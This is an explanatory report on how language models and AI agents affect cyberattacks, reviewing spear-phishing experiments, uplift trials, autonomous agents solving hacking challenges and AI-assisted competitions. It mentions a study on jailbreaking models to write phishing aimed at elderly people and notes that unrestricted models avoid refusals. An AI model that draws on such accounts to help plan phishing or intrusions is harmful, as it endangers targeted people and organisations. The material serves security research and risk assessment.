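# How generative AI changes what cyberattackers can do: target research, disguised malware and exploitation

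## The stages of a cyberattack and what was automated before language models

A cyberattack is an attempt to break into a computer system to steal from it, spy on it, damage it or hold it to ransom. Security researchers use the term "threat actors" for the people and groups behind these attacks, including criminal gangs and state hacking units. Since late 2022, threat actors, like everyone else, have had easy access to language models, which are AI systems trained on text and code that can write either on request. More recently they have also had AI agents, which are language models connected to tools so that they can plan steps, carry them out and react to the results. How much this changes depends on which parts of an attack were already hard. Software did much of the work before 2022, but some of it had proved difficult to automate.

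### An attack from start to finish

Suppose a criminal group wants money from Veldhoek Pumps, an invented Dutch company with 300 employees. The standard model of such an attack comes from *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011) of the defence company Lockheed Martin. They divided an intrusion into seven stages and named the sequence a kill chain, because the attacker has to complete every stage, so the defender can stop the attack at any one of them.

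The first stage is reconnaissance, research on a target's people, systems and weaknesses. For Veldhoek, the group might find out who keeps the books, which suppliers send invoices and what software staff use to log in from home. The group then prepares its malware, which is software written to do harm. Hutchins and colleagues call this preparation weaponization. The next stage is delivering the malware.

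Attackers commonly get in through phishing or an exploit. Phishing uses a deceptive message to get somebody to open a file or hand over a password. Spear phishing is tailored to one person or organisation. For example, Veldhoek's bookkeeper receives a note in good Dutch about a real order, apparently from a real supplier. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a software flaw to gain access or control. Often it works because Veldhoek never installed a fix that the software's maker had already published. A zero-day is a flaw that has no fix when attackers first use it.

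Once the malware runs (exploitation), it sets up a way for the attackers to come back (installation) and contacts a server that they control (command and control). The intruders now have what Hutchins and colleagues call "hands on the keyboard". They look around, collect more passwords and move from the bookkeeper's laptop to the server that holds the pump designs and the backups. Finally, they copy the files, encrypt the originals and demand payment both for the key and for not publishing the copies.

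Later work often uses a more detailed framework, MITRE ATT&CK, which catalogues what attackers have done in real attacks. It sorts their behaviour into tactics, which are goals such as gaining first access, and techniques, which are particular ways of reaching those goals (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025, *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*).

### Files, code patterns and behaviour

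Veldhoek's security firm finds a strange program on the bookkeeper's laptop. An analyst reverse engineers it, which means working out what it does by examining the program itself. The analyst looks for indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as a file fingerprint or a network address, that defenders elsewhere can search for. Attackers make this harder through obfuscation, changing code so that it does the same thing but is more difficult to recognise or understand. Legitimate software companies also obfuscate their code to stop people tampering with their products, so obfuscation alone doesn't show that a program is malicious.

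Defenders can recognise malware at several levels, the simplest of which is the file itself. A program computes a hash, a short fingerprint, from the file's contents, and any identical copy gives the same hash. Matching hashes hardly ever raises a false alarm, but even a trivial change to the file produces a new hash (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023, *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence*).

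Recognising a code pattern means looking for a stretch of code that many versions of the malware share. *Kizzle*, a study of ready-made attack software for web browsers, found that the code reaching victims varied greatly, but the code beneath the packing and obfuscation varied much less because its developers kept reusing their own work. A person or tool has to remove those layers before looking for the shared code.

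Recognising behaviour means watching what a program does when it runs. If a program on the bookkeeper's laptop opens ten thousand documents in a row and overwrites each with scrambled data, it is suspicious almost regardless of what it looks like. Some legitimate programs also open or change thousands of files, though, so this approach causes more false alarms.

Paine and colleagues arrange indicators in a "Pyramid of Pain" by how hard each one is for an attacker to change. From bottom to top, the levels are hashes, network addresses, domain names, the traces an attack leaves on machines and networks, the attacker's tools, and the attacker's whole way of working. The number of indicators falls toward the top, except for a rise at domain names. In January 2023, the open database AlienVault held about 5.5 million hashes of one common type, about 27,000 malware families and 631 groups.

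Traces of past intrusions are so useful to defenders because attackers repeat themselves. Hutchins and colleagues argue that attackers have to reuse tools and infrastructure to keep intrusions economical, and that even a zero-day gains them little if the malware then contacts a server that defenders already block. This argument assumes that replacing tools is expensive. If rewriting a tool for every victim becomes nearly free, attackers have less reason to repeat themselves, at least in their code.

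### What software did before 2022, and what people did

Bulk phishing was already highly automated before language models. Simoiu, Zand and colleagues (2020), in *Who is targeted by email-based phishing and malware?*, counted more than 1.2 billion phishing and malware emails to Gmail users in five months, aimed at 17 million people in an average week. Building the fake websites behind such emails also took little skill. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes phishing kits, off-the-shelf packages that let buyers with no technical knowledge imitate a well-known company's site. The study recorded 4.8 million victims visiting phishing pages in one year, at least 7.42% of whom later suffered a fraudulent transaction. The largest tenth of the attacks drew 89% of the victims, and even some of these attacks used phishing kits.

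Finding machines to attack was also quick. ZMap, a scanner that Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman presented in 2013, could probe every address in IPv4, the internet's older and still common address system, in under 45 minutes from a single computer. A scan like that can find Veldhoek's forgotten login server even if the attacker has never heard of Veldhoek.

Attackers could also buy exploits. *Manufacturing compromise* (Grier, Ballard and colleagues, 2012) studied a market in which attackers paid for a kit or a service to break into visitors' web browsers. According to a co-author's summary, *Paper on Exploit-as-a-Service at CCS 2012*, a handful of kits served 32 prominent malware families, and one kit, Blackhole, accounted for 29% of the malicious web addresses in the data.

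Malware has disguised itself since at least 1990, when a virus called 1260 encrypted its own body and randomised the routine that decrypted it, so that copies looked different from one another. Such code is called polymorphic. Metamorphic code goes further and rewrites all of itself, including the part that does the rewriting. The question about language models is therefore whether they produce better disguises or make good ones available to more attackers.

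Most of the work left to people required understanding. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a forecast from before language models could do much of this work, singled out spear phishing. The attacker must find worthwhile targets, research their social and professional networks, and write messages that are plausible in that setting, normally in the target's language.

In Gmail data, Simoiu and colleagues found that attackers wrote 83% of phishing emails in English. Users in Japan got 78% of their malicious email in Japanese, while users in the Netherlands got under 7% in Dutch. Criminals may have lacked Dutch writers, or the Dutch may read English well enough that translation was unnecessary.

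Attackers also needed people who understood code. A purchased exploit might fail against Veldhoek's version of a program, and then somebody had to work out why and adapt it. Finding a new flaw was even harder; Rodriguez and colleagues note that discovering a zero-day can take an expert months. Somebody also had to choose the next step inside the network, because every company's systems differ and a script that worked on the last victim might fail at Veldhoek.

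### Reaching many or tailoring to each

Attackers therefore faced a trade-off, which security economists had described long before 2022. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, a Microsoft Research paper from the mid-2010s, Herley calls an attack scalable if its cost grows much more slowly than the number of people attacked. Bulk phishing is scalable because a second million emails costs little more than the first. The cost of spear phishing grows in proportion to the number of targets, because each one needs fresh effort. For example, the hours spent on the message to Veldhoek's bookkeeper are of no use against the next company.

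An attacker who spends effort on each target has to choose targets profitable enough to justify it, which is hard. In Herley's example, one potential victim in 10,000 is profitable, and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts to break even. The attacker must therefore find a visible feature that is 500 times as common among profitable victims as among the rest (1/20 divided by 1/10,000). Such features are rare. An earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, uses the same economics to explain why so many careless people come to no harm. Most users never experience most attacks because attacking them is not worth the effort.

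If a language model cuts the cost of each attempt to a tenth, one success in 200 is enough, and the feature need only be 50 times as common. Many more people become worth attacking, even though the attacker is no better at judging who will pay.

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to software flaws. In its simple model, the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit. To use invented figures, at $2 per victim, a flaw in a program with 10 million users brings in $20 million, which easily covers an exploit that costs $1 million. A flaw in a program with 10,000 users brings in only $20,000. The cost of an exploit doesn't fall in proportion to the number of users, so if this one costs $50,000, the attack loses money. If a language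 model cuts that cost to $5,000, the attack makes a profit of $15,000, and having few users no longer protects the program.

Ransomware attackers also treat all victims alike after the break-in, because reading through each victim's files by hand would take too long. Carlini and colleagues ran language models over half a million emails from the collapsed energy company Enron. One model found more than 600 passwords, and over 95% of its hits were correct. A conventional search tool found slightly more than 300, with just under 70% correct. Searching the whole collection cost roughly $60 to $100 with the models and $1.50 with the conventional tool, so in 2025 the better search was not always worth the extra money. Prices have been falling, however. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) quotes $2.50 per million input tokens (word fragments) for OpenAI's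 GPT-5.4. At that price, reading a novel's length of material about one target costs well under a dollar.

A language model on its own can do the reading and writing, but somebody still has to pick the victims, gather the material, send the message and act on the reply. Zhang and colleagues see agents as reducing this remaining labour. Veldhoek contrasts a criminal who gets a well-written Dutch email from a chatbot with one who gives an agent a list of companies and comes back later to see which ones it got into.

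Cheap labour may not remove every limit on attackers. Herley stresses that gaining access to an account does not guarantee getting money out of it. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need accomplices to pass the money on, and the supply of accomplices limits the business more than the supply of passwords does. A language model does not obviously ease that shortage. How much errors matter is also disputed. Carlini and colleagues argue that if models botch 10% of attempted exploits, the attacker loses only about 10% of the value. This seems right for mass attacks, where the attacker loses almost nothing from a failed attempt. It is less convincing inside Veldhoek's network, where one clumsy step can set off an alarm and end the whole intrusion.

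### Who, how fast, how often and against whom

"AI helps attackers" can mean at least four things. AI may let more people attack, such as a novice who could never have broken into Veldhoek alone. It may make an attack faster. It may let the same attackers attack more often. Or it may let them succeed against harder targets, such as the water utility that buys Veldhoek's pumps and has a proper security team. Any such gain is usually called uplift, meaning the improvement in an attacker's results from using AI, compared with the same attacker without it. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish capability uplift, where AI adds skills and so lets more actors launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, where it adds speed and scale.

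*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates yearly harm from the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. In an invented example, 100 groups making 10 attempts each, at a 5% success rate and $200,000 per success, do $10 million of damage a year. Doubling any one of the four factors doubles the total, so a rise in total losses is not enough to show which one changed. It matters which one changed because the remedies differ. Restricting access to a model might keep out novices but do little about an experienced gang that already has a copy of an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run without the maker's supervision.

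Speed affects the terms in that multiplication, though it isn't one of them. A faster group can make more attempts in a year and may also finish before anybody reacts. Oest and colleagues found that defenders detected a phishing attack on average nine hours after the first victim arrived, and that browser warnings took another seven hours to reach their peak. The last victim arrived after 21 hours on average. Phishing crews were therefore already doing much of their work before defenders could fully respond, without using language models.

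Public evidence on the four changes comes from very different sources. Researchers run experiments with people and test AI systems on capture-the-flag challenges (practice hacking tasks with a hidden token that proves success) and cyber ranges (simulated computer networks for testing attack or defence). Analysts take apart recovered malware. AI companies publish what they see in their logs. Investigators reconstruct real intrusions, some of which involved agentic offensive frameworks (software that lets AI agents run many steps of an intrusion, often built for authorised security testing). Others count incidents or model the risk.

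## Experiments on whether people fall for AI-written phishing

Phishing is one of the easier parts of an attack to test on people. Researchers write messages in different ways, send them to comparable groups and measure the click rate, which is the share of recipients who click on a link to a harmless page. They can use such experiments to test whether a language model can do the research and writing that used to limit spear phishing, and to estimate how much each message costs.

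In 2023, people still wrote more effective phishing emails than AI did. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) compared emails by OpenAI's GPT-4 with emails that people had designed around psychological weak points. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, by Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), reports that click rates in that comparison were as high as 44% for the AI emails and 79% for the human-designed ones.

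### The 2024 experiment

The most quoted result comes from Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They recruited 101 people through university email lists and flyers on and around campuses, offering a $5 gift card or donation. Participants gave their affiliation and field of work and expected targeted marketing emails. The researchers mentioned phishing only afterwards.

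The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups of about 25. One group received an ordinary scam email, and 12% clicked. Another received an email written by human experts, and 54% clicked. For the third group, an AI agent searched the public web and wrote a profile of each person's work, interests and colleagues. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet then turned each profile into an email, and 54% of this group clicked too. The fourth group received emails made the same way, but two researchers could correct them before they were sent, which raised the rate only to 56%.

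These percentages represent about three clicks in the control group and 13 or 14 in each of the other groups. The 95% confidence intervals (roughly, the ranges of true rates that fit the results) are about 4% to 29% for the control email and 35% to 71% for the automated ones. So the automated emails clearly beat this particular control. It is much less certain that they did as well as the experts' emails, because a true difference of 20 points in either direction could go unnoticed in groups this small.

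The experts also had a different task, which was to write one email for their whole group inviting students of any background to join research projects. The experiment therefore compares emails that AI tailored to each person with one well-chosen human text. It doesn't show how experts would have done if they had researched each person.

The choice of control matters just as much. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of phishing simulations, describes an experiment without AI in which 7,225 undergraduates received one of several fake emails. A threat about course registration had a click rate of 37.3%, compared with an average of 13.3% across all versions. In Heiding and colleagues' experiment, too, part of the gap between 12% and 54% may come from the theme, since offers of research work appeal to people at universities. The experts' email contained hardly any personal information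 but did as well as the AI's, which also suggests that the theme contributed to the gap.

Later citations tend to omit these qualifications. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on AI-written phishing, cites an industry report for click rates of up to 54% in "AI-enabled phishing operations" and roughly 12% in traditional campaigns. These figures exactly match Heiding and colleagues' results, so they probably come from the same 101 volunteers rather than from criminal operations.

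The findings on research and cost are more reliable. The automated profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases. In another 8% the agent found the right person but little useful information, and in 4% it described the wrong person. The task was easier because participants had already supplied their affiliation and field, and academics have more information about them online than most people. The bookkeeper at Veldhoek Pumps may appear only in a line on the company's contact page.

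AI research and writing together cost about four cents per email. Doing the same work by hand for four targets took 34 minutes per target, including 23 minutes of research. Two of the researchers did this manual work themselves to imitate experienced phishers, according to the journal version, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*. At the average US wage they use elsewhere in the paper, $34.55 an hour, 34 minutes costs almost $20, or nearly 500 times as much as the AI. At the Russian wage they use, $5.47 an hour, it costs about $3, or almost 80 times as much. Neither comparison includes building the tool, which took an estimated 260 hours.

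### Field tests in large organisations

Czybik and colleagues ran a far larger test at a German technical university with 7,741 staff, starting with only email addresses. A web search found public information on 4,010 people. Small open-weight models condensed this information into profiles and wrote individual emails to 3,310 of these people. The exercise was part of the university's compulsory phishing training, but the organisers told staff beforehand that a training campaign was coming.

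The tailored emails had a click rate of 10.0%, compared with 3.7% for a generic email written by an AI model and 4.1% for one written by a person. Czybik and colleagues conclude that tailoring almost triples the click rate. This overstates the effect, because most of the generic emails went to staff with no public information about them, who may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

A fairer comparison uses the generic emails that the researchers also sent to 600 people who did have public information. Of the 547 that arrived, 32 (5.9%) led to a click. The rate for tailored emails that arrived was 10.4% (the published 10.0% includes emails that never arrived). Tailoring therefore multiplied the click rate by about 1.8. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is much smaller than the headline figure.

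The results also varied with how much the models had to work with:

| Public information on the recipient | Tailored by AI | Generic, by AI | Generic, by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| Much | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |

Each generic figure is based on only three to seven clicks, so small differences in those columns mean little. The drop in the tailored column is reliable, but surprising, because a richer profile should produce a better lure. Czybik and colleagues found that with more material the models paraphrased more and kept fewer concrete details, which made the emails less specific to the recipient. People with a large public profile may also be warier, although their response to the generic emails only weakly supports this.

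The researchers also tested emails tailored by a human, which the 2024 experiment did not. A senior researcher with expertise in phishing spent five minutes on the web pages of each of 100 randomly chosen staff and two minutes writing each email. The 99 delivered emails got 24 clicks, more than twice the models' rate. This weakens the general claim that AI had caught up with skilled spear phishers by 2024, though it doesn't contradict Heiding and colleagues, who used a stronger model and whose experts did not tailor their email to individuals.

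The human writer took nearly 12 hours to write 100 emails. The models produced 4,010 in about 50 hours on a single graphics processor, for roughly $120, or three cents each.

Other tests in organisations used AI to write one text for many recipients. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) reports an experiment in which roughly 9,000 university employees were sent phishing emails that seemed to come from inside the organisation. The AI-written emails worked as well as those by the university's communications professionals, and in some cases better. Weinz, Zannone and colleagues (2025) tested three organisations in *The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats*. According to Czybik and colleagues, they found click rates above 30%, particularly in smaller companies, and AI-written messages sometimes did better than traditional ones. Models could therefore already replace competent people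 fairly well for plain writing, though in Germany they still lagged behind in using personal information well.

In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. Each volunteer received one to three emails over a few days, and 12 people (11%) clicked on a link. The 12 clicks came from 268 emails, a rate of 4.5%, which is close to the rate for the generic emails at the German university. The experiment shows that AI-written phishing can fool some older people, but it doesn't show whether AI made the phishing more effective, because it included no human-written emails.

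### What makes a tailored message convincing

Sending people deceptive emails based on their private lives raises ethical problems, so some researchers ask people for their opinions instead. For *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) collected public Instagram posts from 200 accounts and had five language models use them to write almost 18,000 phishing emails, none of which were sent to the account holders. Ten to 15 posts per person gave the models nearly all the useful information they could extract.

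Seventy people recruited online each read three phishing emails and two genuine office emails, without knowing that the study was about AI. Half saw AI-written phishing, and the other half saw real phishing from a database run by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. On a five-point scale of suspicion, the AI emails scored 2.75 and the real phishing 4.44. Participants in the AI group gave the genuine office emails 3.11, so on average they found the phishing slightly less suspicious. They also rated their examples as more realistic, at 4.17 against 3.77.

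The comparison favours the AI, however. The real phishing emails came from reports, so somebody had already recognised them as phishing. The judges were also reading emails written for strangers, so they could not tell which details were false, whereas the account holder might have noticed at once. The emails typically contained between 17 and 50 names, places and similar details, of which only one or two came from the person's posts, and the models had made up most of the rest.

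Even so, the ratings give some idea of what makes readers suspicious. They were more suspicious when an email seemed less personal or its sender less credible. Seven of the ten most suspicious AI emails were poorly personalised, compared with two of the ten least suspicious. Emails that used fake security alarms, romantic approaches or offers of a favour in return for information did worst.

In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), Francia, Hansen and colleagues had people judge emails about their own jobs rather than a stranger's. They asked 180 working adults in the US for their workplace, job title and duties, a colleague's first name and a shared project. GPT-4o then wrote each person eight emails at four levels of detail, from the workplace alone up to the colleague and the project. Each extra level added only 2.4 points on a 100-point scale of convincingness, but it raised the odds that people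 said they would click by 28%, which roughly doubles the odds from the lowest level to the highest.

Details helped when they fitted the recipient's routine. Wrong or vague details raised suspicion, as did a request that would normally have come through another channel. This makes the accuracy of automated research more important than its volume, and may partly explain why the most detailed profiles did so poorly in Germany. The participants knew they were looking at simulated phishing. They had also supplied the facts themselves, so an attacker working from search results would get more of them wrong.

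*Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot by the same group using text messages. Each of 25 people ranked 12 messages written for them, six by GPT-4 and six by students, and marked the point in the ranking above which they would click. They would have clicked on 28.0% of the GPT-4 messages and 21.3% of the students'. The 6.7-point difference is not statistically reliable, since its confidence interval runs from 2.9 points in the students' favour to 16.3 points in GPT-4's. The students were also novices with about 15 minutes to write up to four messages, so even a clear win for GPT-4 would have been weak evidence about how it compares with experienced criminals.

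The topic of the message made a bigger difference than its author. Participants said they would click on 38% of the messages about their job, 19% of those about a hobby and 17% of those about something they had posted on social media. They were no better than chance at telling which messages GPT-4 had written.

### Warnings, mail filters and older models

Click rates were 54% in one experiment and 10% in another, so a single rate can't be generalised very far. Heiding and colleagues' participants had signed up to receive emails and had a reason to be curious about them, which probably raised the rate. But only 60 of the 101 clicked or claimed their reward within a week, so some of the rest may never have opened the message, which would have lowered it. The German staff had just received training material on phishing and instructions to delete anything suspicious, which probably lowered their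 rate. Differences between groups within one experiment are more informative than the rates themselves, if the control is fair.

In Germany, the researchers also made sure that the spam filter let their emails through. This may have made little difference, because when they ran 3,949 of the emails through the university's commercial filter, it flagged only one. But a real campaign would give defenders more clues over time, such as recurring sender names.

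Language models may make better filters. In a test by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97.25% of 363 phishing emails. It raised no false alarms, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails. A filter that wrongly blocked 15% of genuine mail, far too much for any office, would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in a test of that size.

The strongest reason to think these experiments understate what attackers can do now is the age of the models, none of which was released in 2026. Czybik and colleagues chose small models that an attacker could run privately, and when they tried ChatGPT on a few consenting people, it produced better profiles. Their human writer got 24.2% using the same kind of public information, so rates above 10% are clearly possible. Newer models may well match the human writer, but these experiments can't confirm it.

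### From a click to a loss

Suppose a criminal sends 1,000 messages. At the rates from the 2024 experiment, the control email would get 120 clicks and the automated emails 540. At the German rates for people with public information, generic emails would get about 59 clicks and tailored ones about 104. Tailoring by AI therefore adds 420 clicks at the 2024 experiment's rates and about 45 at the German rates.

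The cost of AI-written phishing is much less uncertain. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues put the writing alone at less than half a cent per email, and the cost was three and four cents in the two experiments that included research. At three cents each, the 1,000 German emails cost $30, or about 29 cents per click. At seven minutes per email, the human writer would need 117 hours to write as many and get 242 clicks, or 29 minutes of skilled work per click. A person is still the better choice for a handful of valuable targets, but models are easily the better choice for a thousand ordinary ones, which makes tailoring scalable in Herley's terms.

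When Veldhoek's bookkeeper clicks the link, a web page opens, but the attacker usually still needs the bookkeeper to type in a password or run a file. Even then, a second login check or the security software may stop the attack. An attacker who gets past these still has to get from one laptop or account to something worth money.

Heiding and colleagues had no data on these later steps, so they assumed that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment, the median for legitimate businesses, and that each payment is worth $136. On those assumptions, the 540 clicks would bring in about $1,730 and the 120 clicks about $380. At the lowest and highest rates they considered, 0.6% and 7.9%, the 540 clicks would bring in $440 and $5,800. Their widely quoted estimate that AI makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable depends on these assumptions, and they say their profit estimates are probably too high because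 they leave out the work of turning clicks into money.

A criminal attacking a company may not need more clicks than a generic email gets. If all 300 employees at Veldhoek received one with a click rate of 5.9%, about 18 would click, and at least one click would be practically certain. Tailoring matters more to an attacker who writes to only ten people to stay unnoticed. If each person decides independently, the chance of at least one click is then about 46% with the generic email and 67% with tailored ones.

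For good ethical reasons, none of these experiments tested whether a click led to a stolen password or a lost payment. One of the older volunteers in California who clicked, an 85-year-old retired physician, told Heiding and Lermen that he had recently almost lost money in a real phishing scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

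## Trials of whether AI helps people carry out technical attacks

The phishing experiments end when the target clicks, and the rest of an intrusion takes technical skill. Researchers test whether AI can supply that skill by giving people practice hacking tasks, letting some participants use a language model, and comparing how far each group gets.

In a study described in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in attacking systems, worked for an hour with a search engine and then for another hour with both the search engine and Meta's Llama 3 405B. Because everyone got the model in the second hour, any improvement in that hour could have come from the model or from the earlier hour of practice. A randomised trial avoids this problem by using chance to decide who gets the model.

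### The RAND trial

The research organisation RAND ran such a trial for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people took part, none of them expert hackers (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). Some were novices, and others were classed as "technical", including people with some background in cybersecurity.

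Half the participants could use AI and half could not. The models were among the best available in 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used them as chatbots and had eight hours to work. The tasks covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws. They formed three attack chains, each containing the linked steps of a whole attack.

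Access to AI made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed a whole chain. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. On the harder chains, almost everyone failed with or without AI.

Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not significant either. They also exclude people who didn't finish, so if AI helped some weaker novices finish slowly instead of giving up, their times would make AI look less useful than it was.

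AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain and much less with later ones. Aguirre and colleagues call this early help "onboarding" uplift, and think AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to keep going. In the Veldhoek Pumps example, the novice would understand what the company's forgotten login server is and what might be wrong with it, but still couldn't get from there to the pump designs.

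Refusals also slowed people down. Half of the people with AI had a model refuse to answer at least once, and 40% of those, or about 16 of the 78 people with AI, needed three or more follow-ups. A criminal using a model without such restrictions would not lose this time, so the trial may understate what the same models could have done for criminals.

### What "not significant" means with 157 people

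A difference between groups is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large. A difference that is not significant may mean that AI had no effect, or that the trial was too small to detect its effect.

Suppose that half of the 157 participants were novices and that all of them tried the easiest chain, about 39 with AI and 39 without. If 48% finished with AI and 30% without, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 3 percentage points worse with AI to 39 points better. The 30% is invented, but other plausible values also give a wide interval. The data would therefore be compatible with AI having no effect on novices' success rate or more than doubling it.

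If AI raised the rate from 30% to 48%, a trial with 39 people per group would find a statistically significant difference only about 40% of the time. Detecting that effect 80% of the time would take about 110 people per group. Detecting an increase from 30% to 35% as often, like the 5-point increase among technical participants, would take nearly 1,400 per group.

The trial therefore gives little reason to believe that 2025 chatbots were useless to novices, or that novices gained more than technical participants. Novices gained 13 points more, but on the same assumptions the interval for that difference runs from 17 points in the technical participants' favour to 43 points in the novices' favour.

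The harder chains are somewhat more informative. Eight hours with a leading chatbot was not enough to get people like these participants through a difficult attack, which was a fairly reassuring finding in early 2026. But because nobody finished these chains, they can't show whether AI helps.

### The same challenges with AI agents

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) later tried the same challenges with Claude Code, an Anthropic program that lets a model run commands and write and execute its own code. With the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. By comparison, a single participant's eight hours would cost about $276 at $34.55 an hour, the average US wage used in the phishing estimates.

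The researchers gave the agents simple instructions containing no real security knowledge, and intervened only minimally, when a process hung. In one case, an agent used progress that a different model had already made on the same system, so at least one run had a head start. Sperisen and colleagues treat reusing another model's progress as a risk in its own right, because a half-repaired system might be easier to attack again.

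The two RAND results are compatible because they measure different things. A chatbot gives advice, and the person still has to understand it, type the command, notice when the output looks wrong and describe the problem well enough to get better advice. A novice can fail at any of these steps even if the advice is good. An agent carries out the steps and reads the results itself, so the novice's lack of skill matters much less.

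The models had also improved between the trial and the retest, so RAND's results alone don't show how much of the change came from better models and how much from letting them act.

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 24-hour contest at a US university with 17 new challenges, in which 41 of the 95 competitors used an AI assistant. During the contest, the researchers also ran autonomous agents on the same challenges, using the models that the assistant offered. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 4,900 of the 7,700 points in about four hours of running time, for less than $100. It would have placed second among the human teams, and Claude Code with the same model would have placed third.

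One of the models was Claude Opus 4.1, the same model RAND's volunteers had used when they got stuck. As an agent, it scored well enough for fifth place, so it could already do a good deal of hacking on its own, though on different tasks from RAND's. The quality of the model also mattered, since the same agent scored 4,900 points with Sonnet 4.5 but only 1,100 with the weaker Haiku 3.5. The agents had the advantage of up to three attempts at each challenge.

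In the chat logs, people often did little more than pass commands and output between the model and the computer, which a direct connection would do faster. Most had said beforehand that they would work by trial and error with the assistant, and wanted to understand any code before running it. But under time pressure, they mostly pasted in the whole challenge and asked for a solution. They typically ran a suggested command and reported the output within 23 seconds, and rejected fewer than 1% of suggestions.

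Skilled people could still help an agent. The developers of the best agent went back to the five challenges it had failed and gave it occasional hints and practical help. It solved two more, which would have put it in first place. In one of them, it had originally spent its whole budget trying to open a program that needed a screen on a machine without one. This time, a person told it to read the code instead. The developers already knew where the agent had failed, so the test favoured teamwork.

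No novices took part in RAND's retest, so the claim that novices can now do this is an inference from how little the researchers had to contribute, though it seems reasonable for anyone able to install Claude Code. The larger limitation is that the challenges differ from a real company. Sperisen and colleagues point out that the target systems were passive, with nobody watching for intruders. The challenges are a fair model of Veldhoek if it has never patched its login server and nobody reads the alarms, but a poor model of the water utility with its own security team.

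### Competitions between AI-assisted and human teams

Trials with 157 people are expensive, but hacking competitions attract thousands of unpaid participants, and several now allow AI. The most quoted is NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest run in November 2025 by Hack The Box, a company that sells cybersecurity training. The company's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 human-only teams on the same 36 challenges.

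Reports of this contest variously say that AI raised the solve rate by 60%, by 70% or to 3.2 times the human rate. The figures describe the same event with different denominators:

| What the figure measures | AI-assisted | Human-only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active teams that solved at least one challenge | 72.5% | 46% | 1.6 |
| Share of challenges solved, by teams that solved at least one | 27% | 16% | 1.7 |
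| Share of challenges solved, by all active teams (calculated from the rows above) | 20% | 7% | 2.7 |
| Average of the ratios for each challenge, all active teams | – | – | 3.2 |
| The same average, top 5% of teams | – | – | 1.69 |

An active team is one that attempted at least one challenge. More than half of the active human teams solved nothing. Leaving out teams that solved nothing, as the second row does, improves the human result more than the AI result. Including them raises the ratio from 1.7 to about 2.7.

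The rest of the increase to 3.2 comes from how Hack The Box averaged its results. It calculated the ratio of the AI teams' solve rate to the human teams' for each challenge and then took the mean, which gives a lot of weight to challenges that few people solved. If AI teams solve one challenge 40% of the time and human teams 20%, the ratio is 2. If the rates on a second challenge are 5% and 1%, the ratio is 5. The mean ratio is then 3.5, although the AI teams solved only a little over twice as many challenges overall. The figures are correct, but "3.2 times as good" is the least natural way to read them. Press coverage added to the confusion. SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), for example, gave the 27% and 16% as the rates for "top" teams.

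The reports also give different figures for speed. Hack The Box says that AI-assisted teams were 43% faster, based on the median time among teams that solved each challenge. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* says they were slightly slower on average, and SecurityBrief says that the lower-performing ones were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams. These can all be true, because a few teams whose agents got stuck for a day would raise the average time but barely change the median.

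The best human team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI-assisted team solved 32. But there were 958 human teams and only 120 AI-assisted teams, and the best team from a larger group will tend to score higher even if the two groups are equally good.

Self-selection is a more serious problem for all of these comparisons. NeuroGrid did not randomly assign teams to use AI, although Hack The Box calls it a controlled comparison. A team that enters a contest with a working AI agent has already shown interest, preparation and some technical ability, and might well have beaten the average human team without the agent. A larger contest would make the estimate more precise but no less biased.

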